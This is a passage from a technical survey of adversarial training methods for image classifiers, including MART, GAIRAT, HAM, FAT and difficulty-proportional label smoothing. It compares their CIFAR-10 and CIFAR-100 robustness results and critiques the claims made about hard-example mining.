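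These clean accuracies are low. Teymourian and colleagues got 44.66% with N-FGSM, a one-step method, on a PreActResNet-18. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their models underfit this dataset and argue that SCP suffers more because it assumes a well-trained model. They also think that having many classes makes the estimate of F noisier, but this is doubtful because SCP sums over every class and so computes F exactly for the current weights. Zhao and colleagues did estimate F by sampling on ImageNet, with about one sample for every five classes, and found that the attack worked just as well. A more likely problem is that a single direction captures less of the model's vulnerability when there are many rival classes.

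Both methods do well on the DenseNet-121, where SCP reaches 82.49% clean and 69.79% robust accuracy. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, clean and robust accuracy are much lower for every method. Wei and colleagues say this is because transformers trained from scratch need more data than CIFAR-10 provides and have noisier gradients, which make the search direction less reliable. As evidence of the noise, they measured how much the average size of the input gradient varies between batches, relative to its mean. The variation was 0.345 for ViT-B/16, 0.268 for the DenseNet-121 and 0.247 for the ResNet-18.

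This variation is in the gradient's size, which signed steps ignore, so it is weak evidence that the direction is wrong. The paper also reports that the leading eigenvector's direction is less stable on the transformer, which is more relevant to SCP. Neither measurement can explain why SPP and the older methods also fail on the transformer, and lack of data could account for all of the failures. Transformers can become robust with a suitable training recipe. For example, RobustBench lists XCiT-S12 with 90.06% clean accuracy and 56.14% robust accuracy in ℓ∞.

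### Does SCP flatten the model?

SCP trains on the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, so if it succeeds, the leading eigenvalue of F should be small. Wei and colleagues measured this eigenvalue on CIFAR-10 images for six ResNet-18 models. The last column repeats the AutoAttack accuracies from their main experiment.

| Training method | Median leading eigenvalue | Images with eigenvalue at most 0.01 (%) | AutoAttack, ℓ2 (%) |
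|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 0.1438 | 33.96 | 62.37 |
| TRADES | 0.3011 | 24.36 | 64.93 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.2257 | 26.83 | 64.11 |
| PI-FGSM | 0.1332 | 33.10 | 64.22 |
| SPP | 0.1131 | 32.61 | 70.15 |
| SCP | 0.0287 | 45.03 | 70.47 |

SCP's median eigenvalue is a fifth of the PGD model's, so the method reduces the quantity it targets. But the eigenvalue poorly predicts which model is more robust. TRADES has the largest median of the six but is more robust than plain PGD training. SPP and SCP are equally robust, although SPP's median is four times as high. SPP also has a slightly smaller share of very low eigenvalues than the PGD model, so flattening can't explain its 7.78-point gain.

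Within a single model, the eigenvalue is more informative. Zhao and colleagues tested 800 MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found that the smallest perturbation needed to fool a network fell steadily as the logarithm of the eigenvalue rose.

Comparisons between models are harder because the eigenvalue also depends on confidence. With two classes, it equals p(1 − p) times the squared length of the gradient of the score difference, where p is the probability of either class. If the scores differ by 2, multiplying all scores by 3 leaves the image exactly as vulnerable but lowers the eigenvalue by nearly 80%, because the squared gradient becomes nine times as large while p(1 − p) falls from 0.105 to 0.0025. A low eigenvalue can therefore mean that the model's prediction is stable or only that its softmax has saturated. Comparing the models' confidence on clean images would show how much of SCP's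 reduction is real flattening.

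## Mining hard examples across the training set: MART and HAM

SPP and SCP change which point the search picks around each input. Hard-example mining originally meant choosing which inputs should count in the weight update. MART, GAIRAT and HAM make this choice while keeping an ordinary PGD search on CE. MART bases the choice on the model's confidence before the attack, GAIRAT on how many attack steps it takes before the model misclassifies the input, and HAM on whether the first few steps produce a wrong answer.

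### MART: more weight where the model is unsure

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) began with inputs that a model misclassifies before any attack. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD, and it misclassified 13% of the clean training images. They then retrained it several times, each time treating either these images or an equal number of correctly classified ones differently from the rest.

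Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed lowered robust accuracy sharply, while leaving the correctly classified ones unperturbed had little effect. Replacing the ten-step search with a one-step search made almost no difference for the misclassified images but did some harm for the correctly classified ones. Adding a KL penalty to the training loss helped both sets, and helped the misclassified one more. The training loss therefore seems to matter more than the quality of the search for inputs that the model already gets wrong.

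MART builds this into its training loss. Let p be the prediction on the clean input, q the prediction on the altered one and y the true class. The loss is

−log q_y − log(1 − max over wrong classes j of q_j) + λ · KL(p, q) · (1 − p_y).

The first two terms form the boosted loss. The first is CE, and the second grows as the strongest wrong class gains probability. In the three-class example, the boosted loss is 1.53 at (0.566, 0.566), where the prediction changes, and 1.34 at (0, 0.8), where CE is highest. But MART uses this loss only to update the weights. The search still maximizes CE, so it returns (0, 0.8), and the model never trains on (0.566, 0.566).

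The last term multiplies the TRADES penalty by 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives the true class on the clean input. The factor is 0.03 when p_y is 0.97 and 0.98 when p_y is 0.02, so the same KL divergence gets about 33 times as much weight in the second case. Wang and colleagues first derive a version that applies the penalty only to misclassified inputs, then replace that hard condition with 1 − p_y because training can't optimize it.

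MART puts the heaviest KL penalty on inputs whose clean prediction is wrong, where agreement between the clean and adversarial predictions isn't obviously useful. It reduces this problem in two ways that TRADES doesn't. Its search uses the label, so it is much less likely to return a perturbation that corrects the prediction, and the boosted loss pushes the adversarial prediction towards the correct label at the same time.

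The table gives accuracies for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using the best weights from each run. CW is a search on the margin.

| Training method | Clean (%) | 20-step PGD (%) | CW (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 87.30 | 52.68 | 50.73 |
| TRADES | 84.22 | 56.40 | 51.98 |
| MART | 84.17 | 58.56 | 54.58 |

MART gains 2.16 points over TRADES under PGD and 2.60 under CW, with the same clean accuracy. In ablations on a ResNet-18, robust accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues removed the weighting factor, removed the whole KL term, or replaced the boosted loss with CE. Changing the search from CE to KL did not help. Wang and colleagues also applied the weighted KL term to a growing random share of the training images and found that robustness rose steadily, which they take as support for treating misclassified inputs differently. But they chose the images without regard to whether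 the model classified them correctly, so the experiment shows only that the term helps.

### MART under stronger attacks

All the ablations used 20-step PGD. Gowal and colleagues retrained MART on their WideResNet-28-10 and tested it with their strong suite of attacks. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
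| Plain PGD | 84.85 / 50.80 | 90.93 / 58.41 |
| TRADES | 82.74 / 51.91 | 88.36 / 59.45 |
| MART | 80.51 / 51.93 | 90.45 / 58.25 |

Without extra images, MART is as robust as TRADES but has 2.23 points lower clean accuracy. With extra images, MART is no more robust than plain PGD training. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with MART and extra images had the largest gap between attacks, with 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 60.63% under the strong attack suite. Gowal and colleagues conclude that MART tends to produce moderate gradient masking.

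The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of two methods. Under a 20-step attack, Wang and colleagues reported 65.04% accuracy for MART trained with 500,000 extra images and 63.10% for RST, which applies the TRADES loss to the same images. Under AutoAttack, RST scores 59.53%, while MART scores below the 57.20% that Gowal and colleagues reached without extra images.

Wang and colleagues checked MART for gradient masking. They confirmed that PGD was stronger than FGSM, that direct attacks were stronger than transferred ones, and that SPSA, a gradient-free attack, was no stronger than PGD. MART passed all three checks, so these checks can miss a masking effect of ten points.

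### GAIRAT: counting the steps an input survives

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which weights the whole adversarial loss instead of a KL term. The paper argues that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every altered input, so training should spend that capacity on inputs near a decision boundary. It estimates the distance to the boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps for which the prediction stays correct. With K steps in total, the weight is

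½ · (1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K))).

For λ = 0 and K = 10, an input that survives three steps gets a weight of 0.98, one that survives five gets 0.5, and one that survives seven gets 0.02. An input that survives all ten gets 0.00005, which nearly drops it. The algorithm then rescales the weights within each batch to keep their total fixed. Early in training, when the boundaries are still poor, every weight is 1.

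The GAIRAT paper rejects the loss as a measure of hardness because adversarial training trains the model to keep the loss low at the points the search finds, so hard and easy inputs end up with similar losses.

Compared with plain training on a WideResNet-32-10, GAIRAT raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 51.96% to 57.81% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.92% to 85.75%, using the best weights from each run. With the last weights, it raised robust accuracy from 46.73% to 53.76%.

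In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained the model and attacked it, multiplying the scores by 10 before the softmax while computing the attack. GAIRAT's accuracy fell to 43.89% under 20-step PGD, and to 43.27% with more steps and restarts. Plain training's lowest accuracy was 46.08%, against the unscaled attack. By each method's worst result, GAIRAT is nearly three points less robust than plain training, which it was meant to improve.

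Hitaj and colleagues explain that scaling restores gradients that training had weakened. Signed steps ignore the gradient's size unless it vanishes, so another effect probably contributes. Multiplying the scores makes CE depend almost entirely on the strongest rival class, so the search nearly becomes a search on the margin. In the three-class example, scaling by 10 lowers CE from 0.97 to 0.24 at (0, 0.8) and raises it from 0.92 to 1.55 at (0.566, 0.566), so the point that fools the classifier now has a much higher CE than the other.

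They did not run AutoAttack on this model. A GAIRAT model trained with extra pseudo-labeled images keeps 59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as plain training with such data, so the weighting isn't always harmful. The GAIRAT paper concedes that the method defends well against PGD but not equally well against every attack. It also credits the weighting with reducing robust overfitting, but under the paper's strongest attack, GAIRAT loses 5.29 points between the best and last checkpoints, compared with 5.20 for plain training.

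### HAM: attack briefly, then drop the survivors

MART and GAIRAT run a full attack on every input. Hard adversarial example mining (HAM) stops the attack early on inputs that look safe. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (Lin, Ji and colleagues, 2023) presents HAM as a way to make robustness more equal between classes and to shorten training. On CIFAR-10, with M = 3 and K = 10, each update runs as follows.

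1. Run M steps of PGD on CE for every image in the batch.
2. Drop each image that the model still classifies correctly. It plays no further part in this update.
3. Run the remaining K − M steps on the rest.
4. For each of these, add up the absolute changes in all the scores between one step and the next, and take the largest total, z. The image's weight is 1/(1 + exp(−z − λ)), where λ is a constant.
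5. Update the model to lower the weighted CE at the final altered images.

HAM begins after epoch 50 of 120, shortly before the first cut in the learning rate. Starting it at the beginning made training unstable.

We can work through one batch by hand with the three-class classifier. The five inputs below all belong to class 1. The search starts at each clean input and takes steps of length 0.2 within an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.8, with M = 2, K = 4 and λ = 0.

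| Input | Clean scores | Scores after two steps | Decision | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −2) | (2, 0, 0) | (1.60, 0, 0) | Drop | 0 |
| (0, −1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.60, 0, 0) | Drop | 0 |
| (0.3, −0.9) | (0.9, −0.3, 0.3) | (0.52, −0.42, 0.42) | Drop | 0 |
| (0.5, −0.6) | (0.6, −0.5, 0.5) | (0.24, −0.68, 0.68) | Keep | 0.595 |
| (1, −0.8) | (0.8, −1, 1) | (0.49, −1.25, 1.25) | Keep | 0.602 |

HAM computes 14 gradients for this search instead of 20. Dropping (0, −2) is correct because no perturbation in the ball can fool the classifier there. Dropping (0.3, −0.9) is a mistake, but a longer first stage would avoid it because a third step changes the prediction. Dropping (0, −1) is also a mistake, and more steps would not help because the CE search misses the perturbation that fools the classifier.

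The model misclassified the last input before the attack began, and its prediction never changes. HAM keeps this input because it checks whether the prediction is wrong, not whether it changed. The two checks are equivalent only for inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. Checking for a wrong prediction also avoids the problem that a label-free disagreement term has with misclassified inputs.

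The two inputs that remain have nearly equal weights. With λ = 0, every weight lies between 0.5 and 1, so one image can have at most twice the influence of another. On a deep network the scores can jump further in one step, but jumps of 1 and 4 still give weights of 0.73 and 0.98. A negative λ would spread the weights more.

### Why prediction change works as a filter

A search objective needs a useful gradient, which a yes-or-no test of whether the predicted class has changed does not provide. Combined objectives therefore replace the test with a smooth measure such as KL, which can rise without a change of class. HAM applies the test only after the search has taken its M steps, when no gradient is needed. This lets HAM use the exact 0-1 error, with no weight to tune between loss and disagreement.

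A filter is limited to checking the point that the search has reached. It can reject a pseudo-attack but can't replace it with a better perturbation, so the model isn't trained on an input like (0, −1), where a combined objective might find the error.

### HAM's results

Lin and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 and tested it with 20-step PGD. They compared HAM with plain PGD training, the one-step method FBF and several methods designed for fairness between classes. FRL penalizes classes whose error is far above average, BAT balances how easily attacks leave or enter each class, and CFA adapts the training settings to each class. The clean accuracies come from the 2023 paper, and the CFA results come from their expanded version, published in an IEEE journal in 2024. The table shows accuracies converted from their error rates and includes FRL's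 fairest variant.

| Training method | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Robust, worst class (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 84.62 | 43.38 | 14.50 | 142 |
| FBF | not given | not given | 13.70 | 16 |
| FRL | 80.51 | 46.55 | 27.20 | not given |
| BAT | 86.79 | 50.16 | 24.10 | 498 |
| CFA | not given | 55.90 | 33.60 | not given |
| HAM | 82.94 | 51.95 | 35.80 | 78 |

The worst class gains 21.3 points over plain training. The gap between the best and worst classes falls from 51.2 to 30.9 points while the best class stays at about 66%, so the gain doesn't come from weakening strong classes. Average clean accuracy falls by 1.68 points, but clean accuracy on the worst class rises from 67.0% to 71.1%. CFA is close to HAM on the worst class, and its average robust accuracy is 3.95 points higher.

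Results on the other datasets vary. Each cell gives clean, robust and worst-class robust accuracy, in per cent. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Plain PGD | HAM |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 92.18 / 50.87 / 34.10 | 91.74 / 61.67 / 52.96 |
| Imagenette | 70.83 / 35.52 / 20.77 | 70.60 / 39.01 / 26.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | not given / 20.60 / 0 | not given / 23.00 / 1.00 |

The plain PGD baseline on CIFAR-10 looks weak. It kept 43.38% accuracy under attack, while the plain PGD model that de Jorge and colleagues trained on the same kind of network kept 51.33% under a stronger attack. The lower figure is more typical of a model that has overfitted late in training. HAM may therefore improve average robustness mostly by reducing robust overfitting, which early stopping also does. It is harder to say whether early stopping would also help the worst class without an early-stopped baseline.

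A larger concern is that Lin and colleagues didn't test HAM with AutoAttack. MART and GAIRAT also looked several points better than plain training under 20-step PGD, but lost most or all of that lead under stronger attacks. HAM needs testing under those attacks too because, like GAIRAT, it gives zero or near-zero weight to inputs that survive. Adding HAM to MART raised the worst class's robust accuracy from 24.5% to 49.0%, but this was also measured under 20-step PGD, and MART is known to mask gradients.

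HAM cuts training time by 45% per epoch. If that figure applies only to epochs in which HAM is active, the reduction over a whole run is about 26%, because the first 50 epochs use plain training.

### Dropping or weighting?

Lin and colleagues ran several ablations on CIFAR-10, and most of them concern the choice of what to drop.

| Training | Robust (%) | Robust, worst class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 43.38 | 14.50 |
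| Dropping 40% of images at random | not given | 16.50 |
| Dropping the hard images instead | 47.06 | 16.10 |
| HAM | 51.95 | 35.80 |

Dropping images at random barely helps the worst class, so training on fewer images can't explain HAM's effect there. Dropping the hard images doesn't help it much either. Concentrating training on the images the attack can fool clearly matters, at least for fairness.

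However, the model trained only on the easy images still has average robustness 3.68 points higher than the model trained on all images. Lin and colleagues compare the easy-only model only with HAM and conclude that dropping easy images is right. But if dropping either group improves average robustness, some of HAM's average gain probably comes from a cause common to both approaches, such as less overfitting.

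No experiment isolates the effect of the weighting. The closest is a run that drops the easy images, with no mention of weights, and reaches 50.53% robust accuracy, against 43.50% for standard training in the same comparison. Full HAM scores only 1.42 points higher than this run, which suggests that most of the gain comes from dropping the easy images. A fair test would train HAM with all the remaining weights set to 1 and also report accuracy on the worst class.

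### What the dropped images might have taught

Lin and colleagues argue that easy images interfere with hard ones. They paired easy images with hard ones and found that the loss gradients of the two images had an average cosine similarity of −0.11, so an update that helps one tends to hurt the other slightly. They also observe that classes with more easy images are more robust, but this is nearly true by definition, since an easy image is one that withstands the first steps of an attack.

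The full ten-step attack can still fool some of the images that HAM drops. In the 2023 paper, Lin and colleagues report that 53.6% of training images are easy and that 75% of the images not fooled within three steps are never fooled in ten, which they call a low rate of false positives. If the 53.6% are the images that HAM drops, about 13% of the training set is vulnerable to the full attack but gets no weight, which is more than a fifth of all the images that ten steps can fool.

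Even the safe images may be useful. They can push the boundary further away, preserve a class's typical features and support clean accuracy. The filter limits the risk of forgetting, because an image that becomes vulnerable can return in the next epoch, but the small fall in clean accuracy suggests that the model still loses some knowledge. On CIFAR-100, with 500 images per class, Lin and colleagues suspected that dropping images left too little data, so they added clean images to the loss.

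They don't directly test what a model learns from the dropped images. The closest test is the model trained only on easy images, whose 47.06% robust accuracy shows that a model can learn a good deal from them. More informative tests would keep the easy images at a small weight, or train on their clean versions, and would track whether dropped images later become vulnerable.

Ge, Li and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*. They ranked training images by a running average of the probability that the model gives the true class under attack. In TRADES, they changed the weight of the KL term for only the easiest or the hardest 30%. Raising the weight on the easy images gained more robustness and lost less clean accuracy than raising it on the hard ones. Lowering it on the hard images gained more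 clean accuracy and lost less robustness than lowering it on the easy ones.

They therefore give easy images more robustness training and hard ones less. In one-step training, they use larger attack steps for easy images. The table gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent. GradAlign is a one-step method that keeps gradients aligned across the perturbation ball.

| Method | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, adapted | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, adapted |
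|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBF | 76.13 / 38.94 | 89.22 / 37.27 | 48.47 / 16.93 | 61.29 / 16.75 |
| GradAlign | 75.96 / 38.41 | 76.50 / 40.58 | 48.65 / 17.03 | 49.78 / 17.38 |

With GradAlign, clean and robust accuracy both rise on both datasets. With FBF, clean accuracy rises by about 13 points, while robust accuracy falls by at most 1.67 points. The adapted method also avoids the catastrophic overfitting that occurs in the original later in training.

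The two sets of results can both be right. Ge and colleagues count an image as hard if it stays difficult for the model throughout training, and many of these images are confusing even to people. HAM keeps nearly half of the training set, so most of its hard images are probably ordinary ones close to a decision boundary. The goals also differ, since Ge and colleagues measure averages over all classes. A method that favors easy images could raise the average while leaving cats and deer, the least robust CIFAR-10 classes in HAM's experiments, further behind.

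## Evidence that the hardest perturbations cost accuracy

HAM trains only on images on which an attack quickly fools the model, while Ge and colleagues got better results by demanding less robustness from the hardest images. Several other studies also support demanding less. Some replace the most damaging point around an input with a milder one, and others keep the usual search but reduce the influence of hard inputs. A combined objective changes only which point the search picks, so evidence about hard inputs applies to it indirectly.

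### The mildest perturbation that still fools the model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, propose friendly adversarial training (FAT). Like a combined objective, it looks for a point that changes the prediction, but among such points it takes the one with the lowest loss. For an input x of class y, the rule is to

minimize CE(f(x + η), y) over the ball,
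subject to CE(f(x + η), y) − min over classes k of CE(f(x + η), k) ≥ ρ,

where ρ is a small positive number. The left side of the condition is the log-probability of the predicted class minus that of the true class. Where the model is wrong, this equals the margin, so FAT considers only points with a margin of at least ρ. If the ball contains no such point, FAT maximizes CE as usual.

In the three-class example, with ρ close to zero, the friendly point around (0, −1) is the perturbation (0.765, 0.235). CE is 0.796 there, compared with 0.920 at the point of highest margin and 0.970 at the point of highest CE. The friendly point is very close to the point of highest KL, near (0.75, 0.28). Adding CE to KL moves the search to (0.4, 0.693), where CE is 0.952. FAT and the combined objective both train on misclassified points here, but the losses at those points are at nearly opposite ends of the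 range.

Zhang and colleagues justify the rule with an upper bound on the robust error. A loss that bounds the 0-1 error is at least 1 wherever the model is wrong, so a mild error is enough to show that an input is vulnerable. Using the mild error instead of the maximum loss gives a tighter bound, meaning one closer to the robust error of a given model, but minimizing that bound need not produce a more robust model.

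FAT approximates the rule by stopping PGD early:

1. Run PGD on CE, checking the prediction before each step.
2. Once the prediction is wrong, take τ more steps and stop.
3. If the prediction never changes, stop after K steps.

With τ = K, FAT is plain PGD. For the input (0.3, −0.9) from the HAM example, with steps of length 0.2 and τ = 0, FAT stops after three steps, with a perturbation of length 0.6 and a CE of 0.96. Plain PGD continues to the edge of the ball and reaches a CE of 1.11. Early stopping can shorten a successful attack, but it can't find one that the CE search misses. Around (0, −1), for example, the CE search never changes the prediction, so FAT returns the same pseudo-attack as plain PGD.

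Zhang and colleagues argue that full-strength attacks push images so far across the decision boundary that they land among images of another class, and the model then can't fit both. In their example, a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, the internal representations of the two classes overlapped heavily after 20 steps of PGD but stayed mostly apart when the attack stopped at the first misclassification. Stopping attacks early also creates a curriculum in which the attacks get stronger as the model improves, because an untrained model fails after a few steps and a better one withstands more.

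"Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger", which introduced friendly adversarial training (FAT), concludes that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy, but the RobustBench leaderboard results don't support this. A WideResNet-34-10 trained with FAT has 84.52% clean accuracy and 53.51% accuracy under AutoAttack, while one trained with TRADES has 84.92% and 53.08%. FAT therefore remains robust under a strong attack, but its clean accuracy is no better than that of TRADES and about ten points below that of an undefended network of similar size.

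### Margin maximization with a radius for each input

Margin maximization (MMA), a 2020 method by Gavin Ding and colleagues, also uses milder perturbations for some inputs. It estimates each input's margin, meaning its distance to the nearest decision boundary rather than a difference between scores, and uses this to set a perturbation radius for that input. Inputs closer to the boundary get a smaller radius, and inputs that the model already misclassifies are not perturbed.

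*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) collects results for MMA and other methods. The table gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent. The figures come from several papers, so small differences mean little.

| Method | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD with weight averaging | 83.50 / 49.89 | 87.66 / 52.65 | 57.26 / 25.83 |
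| MMA | 85.50 / 37.20 | 87.80 / 43.10 | 60.60 / 18.40 |
| GAIRAT | 78.70 / 37.70 | 83.00 / 41.80 | 52.00 / 19.80 |

On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, MMA gains 2 points of clean accuracy over plain training but loses nearly 13 points of robust accuracy. On the larger network, it loses more than 9 points of robust accuracy and gains almost no clean accuracy. GAIRAT, which gives more weight to inputs near the decision boundary, is about as weak as MMA under AutoAttack and much less accurate on clean images.

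### Hard images and robust overfitting

FAT and MMA soften the perturbation. Other work attributes robust overfitting, the late fall in robust test accuracy that BETA largely avoided, to certain training images. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) ranks each training image by its average loss under attack throughout training. "Hard" therefore describes an image here, though its rank depends on the attack. The hardest images have unusual features, and some are ambiguous or mislabeled.

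Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, which were either the easiest, the hardest or randomly chosen, with equal numbers from each class. With PGD training at 8/255, the random set produced the usual overfitting and the easiest set produced none. The model trained on the hardest set performed little better than chance on test images, even with longer training or a different optimizer. Ordinary training on the hardest images still gave useful test accuracy, so a model can learn from these images when they are not adversarially perturbed.

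In a run on the full training set, the model fitted the easy images first. Later, as the loss on the hard images began to fall quickly, robust test error rose. The timing fits the paper's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the learning rate and other things also change late in training.

They support it with a theory of linear classifiers. The data come from several components, and the mean of component k lies at a distance r_k from the boundary, so a small r_k means hard data. A model trained only on component l has a robust error of

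Σ_k p_k · Φ(r_k · g(r_l) − ε),

where p_k is the share of test data from component k, Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a, and g increases with r_l. Training on easier data therefore lowers the error on every component.

Suppose nearly all the test data come from a component with r = 2, and g is 0.9 after easy training and 0.5 after hard training. Without an attack, the error rates are 3.6% and 15.9%, a gap of 12 points. At ε = 1 they are 21.2% and 50%, a gap of 29 points. At ε = 2, when both models fail on most inputs, the gap shrinks to 26 points, contrary to Liu and colleagues' statement that it always grows with ε.

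For nonlinear models, they prove that fitting harder data under attack raises a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. They also estimated upper bounds on this constant for trained networks. The estimate was 12 times as high after training on the hardest images as after training on the easiest at ε = 2/255, and 39 times as high at ε = 8/255.

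Liu and colleagues tested the remedy by reducing the influence of hard images in a fast training method that reuses perturbations from earlier epochs. Weighting each image by the probability of its true class under attack raised AutoAttack accuracy from 44.48% to 46.15%. Mixing the labels with a running average of the model's own predictions raised it to 51.17%. They report no clean accuracies for this comparison, so clean accuracy may have fallen.

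They also fine-tuned a robust WideResNet on extra CIFAR-10 data for five epochs. Plain training reached 55.49% accuracy under AutoAttack, and adding a KL penalty between the model's predictions on clean and perturbed images raised this to 56.55%. They argue that the penalty helps because the model usually gets hard images wrong even without an attack, so its clean prediction is an easier target than the true label. If so, a KL term in the training loss can ease training on hard images, whereas one in the search makes the perturbation more disruptive.

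The harm from hard images grew with the size of the ball, so a search that finds more damaging points in the same ball might also increase that harm. This is an inference, because none of these experiments changed the search objective.

### Memorized images help clean accuracy

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) also blame hard inputs in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, but their results complicate the claim that hardness lowers clean accuracy. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by how often a model misclassified them during training, then removed 10,000 from the training set. The robust accuracies below are for a WideResNet-28-10 attacked with A³, a faster attack related to AutoAttack.

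| Training images removed | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

Removing the hardest images raised robust accuracy by 1.56 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.49 points.

An attack affects hard images more than easy ones. Suppose a two-class model scores the right class above the wrong one by 1 on a hard image and by 4 on an easy one. It then gives the wrong class a probability of 0.27 on the hard image and 0.02 on the easy one. An attack that lowers both margins by 0.8 raises these probabilities to 0.45 and 0.04. The size of the weight update depends on this probability, so the attack greatly increases the hard image's influence on training and barely changes the easy one's.

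Lee and colleagues conclude that adversarial training fits hard images by memorizing them. A model trained with the 5,000 hardest images eventually classified up to 100% of them correctly under attack, while one trained without them classified almost none correctly. Models stayed fairly robust on easy images even when they hadn't trained on them. Part of this contrast is expected, because Lee and colleagues defined hard images as ones that models often got wrong.

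Training only on hard images avoids some of that circularity because the models are still evaluated on the usual test set. Each model below was trained on only 10,000 images.

| Training images | Ordinary training, clean (%) | PGD training, clean (%) | PGD training, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10,000 | 78.46 | 61.63 | 39.56 |
| Hardest 10,000 | 77.60 | 19.92 | 8.68 |

PGD training on the hardest images gave robust accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. Most of these images can't be mislabeled, because with ordinary training, models learned almost as much from them as from the easiest images.

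The accompanying theory assumes that hard images have no robust feature and instead have a "memorization feature" that survives an attack in training but not at test time. With m ordinary images and n hard ones, the trained model gives the robust feature a weight proportional to m and the memorization feature a weight proportional to n. Lee and colleagues prove that as n grows, robust accuracy falls on both kinds of image, while clean accuracy falls on ordinary images and rises on hard ones.

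These results require the model to have a nonzero bias, a constant added to every score. Without one, changing n only multiplies the score on each kind of image by a positive number, so the predictions don't change. With two equally common classes and symmetric data, the best bias is zero, so the theory only weakly supports the experiments.

As Lee and colleagues removed hard images, robust accuracy improved until about 20% of the training set was gone, then declined. Their alternative, difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS), keeps every image but lowers the target probability of the true class below 1 for hard ones. The easiest image keeps its ordinary label. The table shows clean accuracy and then accuracy under A³, in per cent, for DPLS, pruning, and uniform smoothing with the same average strength as DPLS.

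| Change to training | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, TRADES | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 / 51.80 | 85.66 / 54.08 | 62.88 / 27.36 | 60.78 / 28.05 |
| Remove hardest 10% | 86.44 / 52.56 | 84.07 / 54.64 | 62.28 / 28.05 | 60.61 / 29.01 |
| Uniform smoothing | 86.96 / 51.99 | 86.32 / 54.02 | 63.02 / 27.67 | 62.43 / 27.83 |
| DPLS | 87.13 / 54.03 | 85.36 / 55.19 | 62.95 / 29.33 | 63.32 / 29.68 |

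DPLS raises robust accuracy by 1.1 to 2.2 points. Clean accuracy changes by at most 0.3 points, except with TRADES on CIFAR-100, where it rises by 2.5. Uniform smoothing hardly changes robustness, so the gain depends on which images receive the softer labels.

DPLS does not change the search, so one could combine it with any search objective. The combined search in SPP also amounts to softening the label, but its soft label determines which perturbation the attack finds, while the one in DPLS limits how confidently the model has to fit the perturbed example.

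### Does failure mean too little training?

Wang and Liu dispute the assumption that a model hasn't learned hard examples well enough, which underlies methods that give those examples more weight. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD, attacked it with 20-step PGD and measured the mean squared difference between its logits on the clean and attacked images. The logits changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. In an ordinarily trained network with random perturbations, they changed more on the images that the model got wrong.

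Wang and Liu treat a small change in the logits as a sign of good learning and conclude that adversarial training learns hard examples too well, where "hard" means an altered input that fools the trained model. But they compare attacks on different images, so differences in distance to the decision boundary can explain the result. An attack that cuts the correct class's logit lead from 1 to -1 changes the prediction, while one that cuts it from 10 to 5 doesn't, although it moves the logits further. A small change at a failure shows that the boundary was close, as Wang and Liu also say, but it doesn't show that extra training moved the boundary there.

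Their measure is a disagreement term, so the result implies that mining hard images by how far an attack moves each image's logits would tend to select images on which the attack failed. This doesn't rule out using disagreement in the search around a single image, where the starting lead is the same for every candidate point.

Wang and Liu's own method, RPAT, keeps the full-strength CE search and adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty encourages the logits to change by equal amounts over the first and second halves of the path from the clean image to the altered one. The predictions for the two images can still differ, as long as the prediction changes smoothly along the path.

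Their next study, *Robust Alignment*, concerns hard inputs. Wang and colleagues weakened the perturbations on images whose predicted class an attack could change using only a tenth of the usual ε, and robust accuracy hardly changed (see the discussion of TRADES). They included only images that the model classified correctly without an attack. The baseline left misclassified images unperturbed, so the experiment can't show whether those need full-strength attacks.

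An image that flips at 0.8/255 probably has many misclassified points within 8/255 of it, and almost any search will find one. Combined objectives should matter more on images further from the boundary, where errors are harder to find. The same experiment showed that full-strength perturbations are essential on those images, so it gives little reason to avoid combined objectives there. It also suggests why FAT can shorten attacks without losing much robustness, since its search stops soonest on images close to the boundary and continues at full strength on images that are harder to flip.

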